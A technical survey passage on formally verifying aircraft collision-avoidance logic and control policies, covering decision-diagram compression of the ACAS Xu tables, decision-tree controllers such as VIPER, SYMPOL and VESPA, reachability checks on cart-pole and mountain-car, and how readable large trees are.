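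For a fixed order, every function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. Two such diagrams that make the same decisions are therefore identical, which makes them easy to compare.

### From 90 million states to half a million nodes

Boniol and colleagues built one diagram for each of the five tables in the December 2020 standard, which correspond to the five possible previous advisories. Each table has about 90 million states. The construction has five steps:

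1. Replace each measurement with its position on the grid, and write the position in bits. The time until loss of vertical separation and the two speeds take four bits each, while the distance and the two angles take six each, for a total of 30.
2. Describe each state as a condition on all 30 bits that only this state satisfies.
3. For each advisory, join the conditions for all its states with "or". This gives five diagrams.
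4. Check that no two diagrams overlap and that together they cover every state. Then delete the largest, since its advisory must be the right one whenever the other four say no.
5. Join the remaining four under two extra bits that select which advisory to ask about.

The bits follow a Gray code, in which neighbouring positions differ by one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes all three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100), but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so the researchers expected Gray code to create more repeated parts. They give no sizes for ordinary binary, so it is unclear how much Gray code helps.

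Reordering the bits helps. For the table whose previous advisory is a strong right turn, an automatic search for a better order cut the number of nodes by 46%, from 902,180 to 483,638. Running the search again from that order changed almost nothing, which suggests that the order is good but does not prove that it is the best.

The search put the bits for the time until loss of vertical separation last. Boniol and colleagues infer that this time has little influence on the advisory, and that splitting the neural networks by it may have been a poor choice. The inference is weak, because an influential variable can also come last. In the three-bit example, one of the smallest diagrams tests y last, even though y matters most because the output is 0 whenever y is 0. Julian and colleagues also found that the region with strong turns shrinks as the time increases, so the time does affect the advisory.

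Thirty bits allow about 1.07 billion patterns, but only 90 million of them represent real states. The diagram might be compressed further because it can return any output for the rest.

### How much of the saving comes from the diagram

The researchers converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and compared the result with every entry in the tables. All the advisories matched. The compiled code has the following sizes, in megabytes:

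| Previous advisory | Table of scores | Advisories at 3 bits each | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 944 | 34 | 2.7 |
| Weak left | 944 | 34 | 1.8 |
| Weak right | 944 | 34 | 1.8 |
| Strong left | 944 | 34 | 2.8 |
| Strong right | 944 | 34 | 2.8 |
| **Total** | **4,720** | **168** | **11.9** |

The diagrams are between 337 and 524 times smaller than the original tables, but much of that saving comes from discarding the scores. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest about 94 megabytes, or roughly one byte per state, as a fairer size for each table. Three bits are enough to distinguish five advisories, which reduces this to 34 megabytes. Dropping the scores therefore makes each table 28 times smaller, and the diagram makes it another 12 to 19 times smaller.

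That is still impressive, at a quarter of a bit per state or less, and is possible because most neighbouring states share an advisory. Other methods could also exploit this, such as storing identical blocks of advisories only once, but the paper does not test any.

The paper also compares the diagrams with a neural network plus a safety net, which it puts at 65 megabytes or more per table. That figure comes from Arthur Clavière's 2023 doctoral thesis, in a setting where one of the table's inputs was fixed, and is not a measurement of a safety net for these tables. Published safety nets range from 39 kilobytes to over 200 megabytes, depending on the system and how engineers store the errors, so the size in one setting is a poor guide to the size in another.

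A rough calculation still favours the diagrams. If the networks take up 2.4 megabytes and each stored error takes 27 bits, there is room for at most 2.8 million errors within the diagrams' 11.9 megabytes, so the networks would have to agree with the tables in about 99.4% of the 449 million states. Christensen and colleagues achieved 99.65%, but on a much simpler system with both speeds fixed.

### Running times

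To find an advisory, the software checks up to four advisories in turn, and each check takes at most 30 tests of the state's bits. Boniol and colleagues timed lookups for 10 million random states on several machines, using the table for when the previous advisory was a strong right turn. Times are in microseconds.

| Machine | Network, average | Diagram, average | Network, slowest | Diagram, slowest |
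|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 0.45 | 3,010 | 2,640 |
| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 7.4 | 16,358 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 2.9 | 5,267 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 5.4 | 4,574 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 3.1 | 1,400 | 188 |
| FPGA | – | 1.4 | – | 2.2 |

On the small boards, the diagram is between 25 and 70 times faster than the network on average. The slowest times matter more for certification, because the system has to respond on time in every case. On the desktop, the slowest lookup took almost 6,000 times as long as the average one. A lookup needs at most about 120 simple tests, too few to explain that delay, so the operating system probably interrupted the program.

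The results for the FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, support this explanation. The program ran there without an operating system, and its slowest lookup took only 2.2 microseconds. However, one diagram used more than 70% of the chip's 4 megabytes of built-in memory, so the five diagrams would not all fit.

### Checking a property by intersection

To check a property, the software builds one diagram for the inputs the property covers and another for the outputs that would violate it. It then intersects both with the diagram of the decision logic. The property holds if the intersection is empty; otherwise, everything in the intersection is a counterexample.

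To check the property "if x is 1, the output is 1" in the three-bit example, the software looks for patterns where x is 1 and the output is 0, and finds those where y is 0. For the property "if y is 0, the output is 0", it looks for patterns where y is 0 and the output is 1, and finds none. An empty set has only one possible diagram, a single 0, so the software recognizes it immediately.

The conditions can also relate inputs to each other. Boniol and colleagues added a property that covers intruders directly behind the ownship, at least 8,500 feet away and no faster than the ownship. The tables always advise "clear of conflict" for these intruders, whatever the previous advisory was.

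The paper exaggerates in calling direct checks of the original tables "computationally prohibitive". Table lookups on the researchers' desktop averaged 123 microseconds, so reading all 449 million entries would take about 15 hours. Their equality check did cover every entry. Looking up the same states in the diagrams would take less than four minutes. An intersection also returns all the violations together, in a form engineers can count or combine with further conditions.

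As with rounded networks, if measurements inside the property's range round to grid points just outside it, a complete check must include those points. The paper does not say whether its checks do.

### When the table breaks the property

Boniol and colleagues report that the tables violate four of the ten standard properties for at least one previous advisory:

| Property | The tables fail if the previous advisory was | Reluplex's result for the networks |
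|---|---|---|
| 1. Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Clear of conflict, strong left or strong right | Proved for 41 of 45 |
| 2. "Clear of conflict" not the worst advisory | Clear of conflict, strong left or strong right | Violated by 35 of 36 |
| 5. Strong right for a very close intruder ahead to the left | Weak right or strong right | Proved for one |
| 7. No strong turn when vertical separation is large | Weak left or weak right | Timed out on one |

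They conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the tables, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Reluplex never proved property 7, and it found violations of property 2 in almost every network. It proved property 5 only for a network whose previous advisory is "clear of conflict", and the tables satisfy the property in that case. It also proved properties 6, 9 and 10 for one network each, and these hold in the tables whatever the previous advisory was.

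The diagrams cannot express property 1, which concerns a score, because they contain no scores. They cannot express property 2 either, because they record the best advisory but not the worst. The two properties cover the same inputs and fail for the same three previous advisories. The researchers may therefore have checked a substitute for both, such as "the advisory is 'clear of conflict'". A table that advised a turn would fail this substitute but might still satisfy the original properties. Only the failures of properties 5 and 7 clearly concern the properties as first written.

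Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the properties should define correct behaviour. In these cases, the tables seem the better standard. Property 5 covers intruders between 250 and 400 feet away. At the same altitude, that is already a near-collision, so the choice of turn hardly matters. Property 2 covers a fast ownship at least 56,000 feet from a slow intruder. If the intruder is straight ahead, the ownship could reach it in about 49 seconds, so continuing an earlier turn may be sensible.

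Some researchers nevertheless take the property as given. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) identifies property 2 as the one most networks violate, and tests methods of altering networks to remove violations. This is reasonable for comparing repair methods, but on a real aircraft such a repair could remove behaviour that the designers consider acceptable.

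The table can also be wrong, as Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues showed for the airliner vertical logic in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They derived a formula for the positions from which following a given advisory is safe, and proved it correct for aircraft that do not turn and an intruder that holds its vertical speed. They then applied the formula to all 649 billion grid points that the score table covers.

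With a pilot delay of three seconds, the table's advisory was either safe or impossible to improve on at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory did not satisfy the formula, but another advisory did.

In a second comparison, which assumed that the pilot reacts immediately, 2.4% of the points failed in the same way. In one of those cases, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above is descending at the same rate. The aircraft would have passed each other safely, but the table's instruction to stop climbing leads to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers began to improve.

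In many other cases, the property was too strict. It assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, but ACAS X would often have issued a better one later. When a violation occurs, someone therefore has to work through the encounter to find out whether the table or the property is at fault.

### Why the scores matter

Boniol and colleagues say that their diagrams cannot handle several intruders, because ACAS Xu chooses an advisory by combining the scores for each one. Suppose, with invented costs, that there are two intruders:

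| | Left | Straight ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for intruder A | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Cost for intruder B | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Turning left is best for A and flying straight is best for B, but turning right has the lowest total cost. Turning right is also best if the system compares the worst cost for each action. A diagram that returned only "left" for A and "straight ahead" for B would not show that turning right is best overall.

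The diagrams, which the paper says support encounters with a single intruder, do so only if the system treats the intruder's position as known. ACAS Xu normally averages the scores across several plausible positions, even for one intruder. In their 2025 survey, Katz and colleagues say that this use of uncertainty improves on TCAS, which works from a single estimate. An ACAS Xu that relied on advisory-only diagrams would lose that improvement.

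Interpolation between grid points requires scores for the same reason. Jeannin and colleagues show that an advisory can be the best in the middle of a grid cell without being the best at any corner. The diagrams avoid this problem because the horizontal logic uses the nearest grid point, but the method would not reproduce the decisions of a table that interpolates.

An algebraic decision diagram can keep the scores because it has numbers at its ends instead of 0 and 1. Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues (2000) used such diagrams for exact dynamic programming on problems with up to 34 billion states. The diagrams are smaller when the same numbers recur often. Advisories are constant over large regions, but collision scores tend to change with distance, so there may be much less to merge. Boniol and colleagues estimate that encoding the lowest cost would take about 15 more bits, and they expect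 the diagrams to become substantially larger.

Storing approximate values could make the diagram smaller, as *APRICODD* (St-Aubin, Hoey and Boutilier) does. If every stored score were within 0.1 of the original, every weighted average would be too, so the chosen advisory's true average could be at most 0.2 worse than the best. The diagram would no longer be guaranteed to choose the same advisory as the original table, but the loss would have a known limit. No one appears to have tried this on the ACAS Xu tables, so the size of such a diagram is unknown.

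## Learning decision trees as controllers and proving them safe

A decision diagram compresses an existing table, but many control problems have no such table because the states are continuous and the designer has only a simulator or a trained neural network. A decision tree can still act as the controller, but the designer has to train it first and then prove it safe.

Researchers mostly test these methods on two small problems. In cart-pole, a pole stands on a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In mountain-car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. The state consists of the car's position and velocity.

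### Imitating a neural network

Trial-and-error training, known as reinforcement learning, works much better for neural networks than for trees. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an older method that trains a tree directly. After 200,000 practice runs of cart-pole it scored 104 out of 200. Their own method, VIPER, trains a network first and then teaches a tree to imitate it:

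1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. In the first round the controller is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
5. Fit a new tree to this set with a standard tree-building algorithm, and go back to step 1.

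After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. VIPER runs the tree in step 1 because an imperfect tree drifts into states that the network never visits, and the training data must include examples of what to do there.

The weighting in step 4 is VIPER's main addition to an earlier method called DAgger. A state's weight is V − min Q, where V is the network's estimate of the total future reward from that state and min Q is its estimate after the worst possible action. Suppose, with invented figures, that when a car is far from an obstacle, the estimated reward is 10 if it brakes and 9.9 if it coasts, and when it is close, the estimated reward is 10 if it brakes and 0 if it coasts. The weights are 0.1 and 10, so the close state appears in the training set 100 times as often.

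Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show that counting how often a controller disagrees with the best policy is not enough to judge it. A large prize lies through a side exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. A controller that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the exit, but it misses the exit and earns nothing. One that always goes right collects nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere. When Julian and colleagues tried regression trees on the ACAS Xu table, they did not weight errors by how much reward each would lose.

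### What VIPER could prove in 2018

| Task | Tree size | Tree's score | Network's score | What the researchers proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | How far five chosen states can change before the action does |
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 | The controller never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for 10 steps |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated runner | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

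The Pong tree was small for its performance. A tree trained with DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to get the same perfect score. The Pong tree's inputs were numbers extracted from the screen image, such as the ball's position and the paddle's velocity. A proof about such a tree does not cover errors in extracting those numbers.

To find how far a state can change before the action changes, the software calculates the distance from the state to the box of each leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. This took less than 2.9 seconds for each of the five states. For a network with the same inputs, Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth, even though it had to find the distance only to within 0.1. Today's faster solvers would narrow the gap. The comparison also tests an open-loop property, where trees have the clearest advantage.

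In toy Pong, the player faces a wall instead of an opponent and loses if the ball gets past the paddle. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove the closed-loop property that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. Repeating that argument would have covered a game of any length. The solver instead found a counterexample, although the tree had played 50 perfect games. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it.

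They found two repairs. The first adds one test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree went wrong. The second makes the paddle slightly longer, which changes the game rather than the controller. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses. Adding the test leaves every decision outside the faulty region unchanged, much like correcting one entry in a table. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but the researchers could not tell whether it would fail on others.

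The cart-pole proof is much weaker than one would expect from the perfect score, because it covers only ten steps, or a fifth of a second, and uses a simplified, linear model of the physics.

### Other ways to obtain a tree

Imitation can lose a lot of performance when the tree has to be small enough to read. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains the tree directly with gradients, as neural networks are trained. This is difficult because gradient training makes small changes by following the slope of the result, and a small change to a threshold usually changes nothing, so the slope is zero.

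SYMPOL makes hard yes-or-no decisions when the tree acts but calculates slopes as if each test were a smooth S-shaped curve. Suppose a test checks whether the speed is above 2, and the speed is 1.9. The tree acts on a "no". The smooth curve gives 0.475 instead of 0, and its slope shows that lowering the threshold would push the answer towards "yes". The finished tree is an ordinary axis-aligned tree, so it needs no conversion after training.

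Marton and colleagues compared SYMPOL with two methods that, unlike SYMPOL, convert a trained model into the final tree. One trains a tree to imitate a neural network, using a simplified version of VIPER. The other trains a tree with smooth tests and then replaces them with hard ones. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Average nodes | Cart-pole | Acrobot | Lunar lander | Mountain-car | Pendulum |
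|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | 50.5 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Imitation, depth 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Smooth tree made hard | 16.5 | 128 | −205 | −221 | −10 | −1,343 |
| Neural network | – | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

SYMPOL matches the neural network on the easier tasks but falls far behind it on lunar lander. Marton and colleagues acknowledge that trees may be a poor fit for physical relationships. Trees do better in grid worlds where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava".

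In one grid world, reading the tree revealed a fault that wasn't apparent from the score. The agent was supposed to avoid lava and reach a goal, but the tree contained no test for the goal. It followed the wall and stayed out of the lava, which happened to lead to the goal in the training layout. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree on varied layouts, and it solved the task. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen the fault by inspecting their weights.

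Neither imitation nor gradient training guarantees the best tree of a given size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) turns the choice of tree into an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables record which threshold each node uses and which action each leaf takes. A standard solver maximizes the expected reward and, given enough time, can prove that no better tree of that size exists. Trees with seven tests came close to the best possible performance in 8 of 13 problems.

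Vos and Verwer also point out that if the network's behaviour is too complicated for a small tree, imitation may use the tree's few tests to copy the network in states that the tree itself will never reach. The integer program avoids this, but it needs a variable for every pair of state and test. For a tree with seven tests and the 449 million states of the 2020 ACAS Xu tables, it would need about 3.1 billion of these variables alone.

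*In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) presents a method that needs only a simulator. The program searches all trees of a given size with thresholds from a fixed list. With n tests, P possible predicates and A actions, there can be P^n × A^(n+1) trees of one shape, so three tests, 100 predicates and two actions already give 16 million. The program uses the input values from each simulation to skip most of these trees. For example, if it has tried the threshold 1 and the input never fell between 1 and 2, it skips the threshold 2 because the run would be the same. The resulting tree is optimal for the listed thresholds and the simulated starting states, but the search does not prove anything about other starting states.

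### Compressing a controller that is already correct

If the problem has a finite model, software can compute a full table of actions and then convert it into a tree. An exact conversion keeps all the table's guarantees. Finding the smallest such tree is NP-complete, so practical tools build trees greedily, one test at a time.

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) makes the tree smaller by allowing a limited loss of performance. In its example, a robot has to reach a repair site on a hillside without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it downhill. An exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that do not matter, such as those in places the robot never reaches, reduces it to 21 nodes without any loss. If the probability of success may drop by up to 0.001, a tree with five nodes is enough. It sends the robot up to the top edge, then right, then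 down. The tool calculates the tree's actual performance before returning the tree, so the limit on the loss is guaranteed.

A loss of 0.001 would be far too large for collision avoidance, because it would allow ten extra near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, when the ACAS Xu table had about 1.5 in simulation. An engineer would have to set a much lower limit, and the tree might then be much larger. The method's most striking result is also partly due to easy test problems. With an allowed loss of 0.01, nearly half of the benchmarks needed only a single-node tree, meaning the controller could always attempt the same action.

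### Following a set of states around the loop

The tree covers only half of a closed-loop property, since the physics determines where each action leads. The usual check follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with a box that contains every possible starting state.
2. Cut it along the boundaries of the tree's leaves, so that each piece has a single action.
3. Calculate where that action takes each piece, and enclose the result in a new box.
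4. If a box overlaps the unsafe region, stop. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) gives a cart-pole tree with three leaves. The tree pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 radians, which means the pole leans left. Otherwise, it pushes left if the pole's angular velocity is at most −0.201 radians per second, and right if it is higher.

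Suppose the angle and the angular velocity both start between −0.05 and 0.05. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore gravity and suppose that a push to the left adds 0.3 to the angular velocity, while a push to the right subtracts 0.3. The angle changes by 0.02 times the angular velocity before the push. Two steps look like this:

| Step | Angle before | Velocity before | Push | Angle after | Velocity after |
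|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.050 to −0.014 | −0.05 to 0.05 | Left | −0.051 to −0.013 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| 1 | −0.014 to 0.050 | −0.05 to 0.05 | Right | −0.015 to 0.051 | −0.35 to −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.051 to −0.014 | 0.25 to 0.35 | Left | −0.046 to −0.007 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.014 to −0.013 | 0.25 to 0.35 | Right | −0.009 to −0.006 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.015 to 0.051 | −0.35 to −0.25 | Left | −0.022 to 0.046 | −0.05 to 0.05 |

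The starting box splits in two because it crosses the angle of −0.014. In the second step, the box that leans further left crosses that angle and splits again. The other box also crosses it, but both leaves it touches push left, so it can stay whole. After two steps there are three boxes, and the angle has never gone beyond 0.051 in either direction.

The boxes also contain states that cannot occur. The first row ends in a box that includes an angle of −0.013 with a velocity of 0.25. In that row, a pole reaches −0.013 only if it starts at −0.014 with a velocity of 0.05, and it then ends with a velocity of 0.35, not 0.25. Such extra states can cause further splits, which add more extra states, so the error grows from step to step. The method is sound but not complete, because a box that touches the unsafe region may be a false alarm.

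Schilling and colleagues enclose the states in curved shapes that fit more tightly than boxes. They also cover the time between decisions, when a check at separate moments, such as Bak and Tran's once-per-second check, can miss a brief violation. Schilling's team proved that the three-leaf tree keeps the pole within 0.06 radians of upright. (The paper prints the unit as degrees, but the starting angles already reach almost 3 degrees, so 0.06 degrees can't be right.) The proof holds for unlimited time because the analysis eventually produced only angles and angular velocities that it had already covered, but it does not show that the cart stays on a track of limited length.

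The paper also reports checking a 177-node tree that flies a small quadrotor along a planned path. To verify the neural network that this tree imitates, earlier researchers had divided the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes. The paper gives the time for the tree as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Either is much faster than the network's verification, although the two studies used different tools.

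### Why a readable tree can be hard to check

One decision by a three-leaf tree is easy to follow, but the result of 200 decisions in a row can be hard to predict. Schilling and colleagues prove that, without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every tree-controlled system whether it reaches its goal while avoiding errors. The problem is undecidable even when the physics is so simple that each action just adds a set of numbers to the state.

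The proof builds a tree that runs a computer program. The state consists of two counters and a line number. The tree tests the line number to find the current instruction, and each leaf makes the changes that the instruction requires:

- For "line 3: add one to the first counter", the leaf adds 1 to the first counter and 1 to the line number.
- For "line 4: if the first counter is zero, go to line 9", the tree tests the counter. One leaf adds 5 to the line number and the other adds 1.
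- For "line 9: stop", the leaf subtracts 9 from the line number. The goal is a line number of zero.

Programs with two counters can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they stop. A method that could always decide whether the tree reaches its goal would solve this problem, so no such method exists. Every branch of such a tree is easy to read, but the tree could implement a search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. Proving that it never reaches its goal would then require proving the conjecture.

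With a limit on the number of steps, the problem becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. No known method is fast in every case. The hardness proof uses one state variable for each memory cell of the simulated computer and possibly a very large number of steps, so it does not rule out checking a controller with four inputs for 200 steps.

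Splitting is what makes verification difficult in practice. If every box split across all three leaves at every step, 200 steps would produce 3^200, or about 3 × 10^95, boxes. Real systems split far less often, and Schilling and colleagues found that the number of times the set straddles a boundary matters more than the size of the tree. Cart-pole is difficult because a good controller constantly changes direction. They could not verify a controller that has to swing the pole up from a hanging position.

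The same theoretical barrier applies to neural networks. Trees can even be at a disadvantage, because a tree can assign opposite actions to two nearly identical states, whereas a network that outputs a continuous force usually responds to them similarly. Networks that choose from a list of actions, as in ACAS Xu, can switch between actions as suddenly as trees do.

### Retraining on failed proofs

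When a controller fails a check, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses the failure to improve it instead of training a new one from scratch. The verifier follows boxes through a SYMPOL tree as described above, and discards any box that lies inside another with the same action. When a box reaches the unsafe region, the program traces it back to the earlier states that led there. It then continues training the tree, with half of the practice runs starting from those states, and checks the result again.

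To find out how much the counterexamples helped, König and colleagues ran the same loop with ordinary starting states.

| | Cart-pole | Mountain-car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the pole and cart within limits for 200 steps | Reach the top within 200 steps |
| Proved before retraining | 63.8 steps on average | 55.7% of starting regions |
| Proved after VESPA | At least 92.7 steps | 99.6% of starting regions |
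| Proved after ordinary retraining | At least 85.2 steps | 99.2% of starting regions |
| Runs fully proved by VESPA | 0 of 48 | 53 of 60 |
| Runs fully proved by ordinary retraining | 0 of 48 | 46 of 60 |
| Average score before and after VESPA | 496 and 423 | 84 and 92 |

The mountain-car result is impressive because each of those 53 proofs covers every permitted starting position and all 200 steps, whereas earlier proofs covered only 15 to 30% of the starting positions. The trees also got better at the task.

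However, most of the improvement on both problems came from further training and from keeping only trees that passed more of the check. On cart-pole, ordinary retraining added 21.4 steps and VESPA added 28.9. On mountain-car, only VESPA succeeded in 11 pairs of runs, and only ordinary retraining succeeded in 4. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The evidence that counterexamples speed up training is stronger, since VESPA needed two rounds on cart-pole to reach the average that ordinary retraining reached after ten.

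The cart-pole proofs still cover less than two seconds (92.7 steps of 0.02 seconds each), short of the four-second goal. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, so the true figure may be higher. False alarms also lower the figures. When König and colleagues divided the starting states behind a failure into 16 smaller boxes, the failure moved to a later step or disappeared in 16 of 21 cases. The 63.8 steps therefore partly reflect the verifier's imprecision. The drop in score is a real drawback, though König and colleagues suspect that it arose because the new practice runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

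Their most useful finding for engineers is that a high score is weak evidence of safety, even when the score measures exactly what the safety property requires. They selected six cart-pole controllers that scored at least 490 out of 500, three from VIPER and three from SYMPOL. All six passed a ten-step check like the one from 2018, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27 steps.

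At least one of these alarms was real, because one of the VIPER trees failed in 12 of 100 million simulated starts. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,300 chance of revealing that fault. Ordinary testing could not have measured a failure rate of one in eight million, and whether that rate is acceptable depends on the system.

### Turning a network into an exact tree

A tree trained to imitate a network makes different decisions in some states, so a proof about the tree does not apply to the network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) describes how to build a tree that makes the same decision as the network for every input, so engineers can verify the tree and run the network.

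The method turns each unit's on-off switch into a test. Once these tests have determined which units are on, every output is a linear formula, and further tests find the largest. In the paper's example, a network has one hidden unit, max(0, x), and three outputs: 0.001, 0 and the hidden unit's value. The network chooses the largest output. If x is at most 0, the unit is off and the first output is largest. If x is positive, the unit is on, and the third output is largest only when x exceeds 0.001. The tree therefore has two tests and three leaves.

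Chang and colleagues call this a soft decision tree, although each input follows a single path, as in an ordinary tree. The tests use weighted sums of the inputs, so the leaves are regions with slanted sides rather than boxes. The tree is therefore harder to read, and the simple cuts in the cart-pole example no longer work.

The conversion leaves out any branch that no input can reach, and it took less than a minute for every controller tested. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree grows only polynomially with layer width, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. For a public ACAS Xu network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, the upper limit is roughly 10^40 nodes. The actual tree could be far smaller, but the result doesn't guarantee that it would fit in a computer's memory.

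Checking the tree instead of the network was up to 21 times faster on mountain-car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. These speedups are for a method that encloses the possible states in a rectangle after every step or two, which can cause false alarms. Chang and colleagues also tried to check the whole run exactly, as a single problem. For a mountain-car network with one hidden unit, the solver exceeded its limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) on runs of more than 38 steps. For the equivalent tree, which has only three leaves, it exceeded the limit on runs of more than 64 steps. On cart-pole, neither the network nor the tree could be checked within the limit for runs of more than 10 steps.

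## Whether deep trees and large tree ensembles stay transparent

A person can easily read the three-leaf cart-pole tree, and a program can analyze it fairly easily. Harder tasks can need trees with thousands of leaves or ensembles of hundreds of trees. People often call all of these models transparent, but the word can mean either that a person can follow the model or that a program can check it exactly, and a large model may have only one of these properties.

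### What a person can follow

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several kinds of transparency, two of which matter here. A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output from an input by hand in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. For example, a tree node that tests whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150 makes sense without the rest of the tree.

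A complete tree of depth 20 has 2^20 leaves, or about a million, but each prediction follows only 20 tests. At five seconds per test or leaf, a person could trace one prediction in under two minutes but would need about 60 days without a break to read every leaf. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. An accident investigator can find out why an aircraft turned left by tracing one path, but an engineer who wants to know whether it could ever turn left into an intruder has to check all the leaves.

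Lipton also points out that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The tree of depth 20 has almost 80 times as many tests as a public ACAS Xu network has weights and biases. But a single decision is still far easier to follow in the tree, because it takes at most 20 tests, while computing one advisory with the network takes about 13,000 multiplications.

Much of that advantage disappears in an ensemble. Tracing one prediction through 25 trees of depth 20 takes 500 tests, or about 40 minutes at the same pace. Each test still makes sense, but with gradient boosting the numbers in the leaves usually don't make sense on their own, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. For example, a leaf may add 0.03 to the score for a left turn only because the earlier trees scored it too low.

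Designers can keep a single tree simulatable by limiting its depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does. There is no agreed limit, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to measure simulatability.

### Experiments with readers

In experiments, decision trees help people make decisions mainly while they can see the tree. *Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) reports an experiment in which people sorted records into categories using rules from a decision tree. In one scenario, the tree had a depth of 7 and ten leaves for the category of interest. People sorted the records accurately with the rules in front of them and much less accurately from memory. An operator who has to anticipate a system's behaviour in an emergency is closer to working from memory.

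People also find trees easier to work with than networks. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants answered five prompts using a tree, a list of if-then rules or a neural network. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable. The study was small, with about 15 participants, judging from its statistics.

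*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested how well 231 people could predict a software agent's actions. They predicted them more accurately from a tree than from a written description, but they rated one of the written descriptions as more useful. Participants with little computing experience did better with that description than with the tree. Some lay participants in *EUCA* (2021) objected even to a tree with two features and two layers, and one called it "more like a program in process".

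Other studies examine tree shape. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) varied the number of leaves, the number of branches per node and the depth. They also separately analyzed how deep into the tree each question led the reader, which is close to Lipton's distinction between the whole model and a single prediction. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues used rules from trees to train people to recognize suspected cancer. They found that comprehension correlated with the tree's characteristics and warn that too many rules overload the learner.

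Readers need software to find the important rules in an ensemble. *VisRuler* (2021) presents a visual tool for this. Users of the tool answered the two questions that took them longest almost entirely correctly, but spent about six minutes on each.

In most of these tasks, people apply a model to a case. A safety reviewer instead has to notice one wrong leaf among hundreds, which is probably harder, so the experiments are only weak evidence that people can find faults in a large tree.

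### Why a path can be a poor explanation

The path through a tree shows how the model reached its output, but it can contain many tests that made no difference. In the 18-test braking tree, a car at a speed of 10 and a distance of 18 goes through every test before it reaches "brake". Only two of them matter, because every car with a speed above 9 and a distance of at most 18 brakes, whatever the results of the other 16.

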